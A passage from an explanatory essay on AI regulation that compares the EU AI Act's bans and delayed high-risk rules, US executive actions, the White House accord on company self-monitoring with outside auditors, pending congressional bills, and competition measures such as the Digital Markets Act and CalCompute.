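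Exempting small developers solves this, but it also exempts products like the software Crawford complained about, which grades children's emotions. That software needs far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, so a frontier threshold would not cover it, yet a small company can sell it to thousands of schools. A law against bias and deepfakes, which Li faulted SB 1047 for leaving out, would have to cover many more small developers than SB 1047 did. Legislators can avoid some of these problems by banning a few uses outright, since a ban requires no audit.

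### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does this, and it regulates both uses and frontier models. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A French school could not legally use 4 Little Trees to assess its pupils' feelings. This is close to what Crawford asked for in education and employment. Her request also covered criminal justice, where the Act classes emotion recognition as "high-risk" and allows it under conditions.

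Those conditions will come late. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains. Their providers will have to manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but that June the EU's governments approved a delay of at least 16 months. In Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, they justified it as a way to give businesses legal certainty and make Europe more competitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed in July that the amendments were in force. The main dates are now:

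| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including emotion recognition at work and in schools |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office can enforce those duties |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or images of child abuse; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content |
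| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into products |

The Act presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, pose "systemic risk". Their developers must test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Apertus used about 60% of that amount, so these duties don't apply to it, and developers of open models below the threshold are exempt from some of the paperwork. This partly addresses Li's concern about universities. The new ban on sexual deepfakes addresses another of her complaints.

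The delay affects Crawford's priorities more than those of people worried about catastrophe. The AI Office gained its full enforcement role on schedule in August 2026, according to HaystackID. But job applicants rejected by a biased hiring program must wait until the end of 2027 for the Act's main protections. Older laws on discrimination and personal data still apply.

### The United States

The federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

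On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Mascellino describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members receives the results. The signatories accepted that some of this might eventually become law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

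The companies have since agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

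This is self-regulation checked by an outside auditor, but each company hires its own auditor, who reports to its board. Li's California group also wanted independent checks, but it wanted the public to see more of the evidence and warned that auditors need the right incentives. A coalition of advocacy groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation went further in September 2026, when it wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", with compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

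Congress has three serious proposals before it, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ over who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance:

| Proposal | Who tests models | Main features |
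|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards; liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, when its sponsors presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version scaled duties to the developer's size, which would have addressed much of the worry about start-ups. The MONITOR Act is the hardest to reconcile with Li's 2024 objections, because a developer would need permission before publishing an advanced open model. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest and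 the only one with support from both parties, but most of it would take effect 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow.

### Rules that affect concentration

Almost all of these measures deal with safety or misuse. The AI Act would leave the ownership of data and computing power as it is, and so would the White House accord and the three congressional proposals, as described. Some of the measures could even entrench the largest companies, because a firm with hundreds of lawyers can get through a licensing process that would exhaust a start-up's resources. However, published test results would help customers compare a small developer's model with a famous one, and Bommasani and colleagues count competition among the benefits of disclosure.

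SB 53 is a partial exception. Besides its safety rules, it set up a consortium to draw up a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California that resembles the national resource Li has long argued for. The legislature would still have to pay for the machines.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law from 2022, is a more direct tool. It bars Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, among others, from combining a person's data across their main services without consent, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. This limits one of their advantages in data, but they keep it when users consent. On talent, California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, so researchers there can leave a large company for a rival or a university, though large companies can hire them back just as easily.
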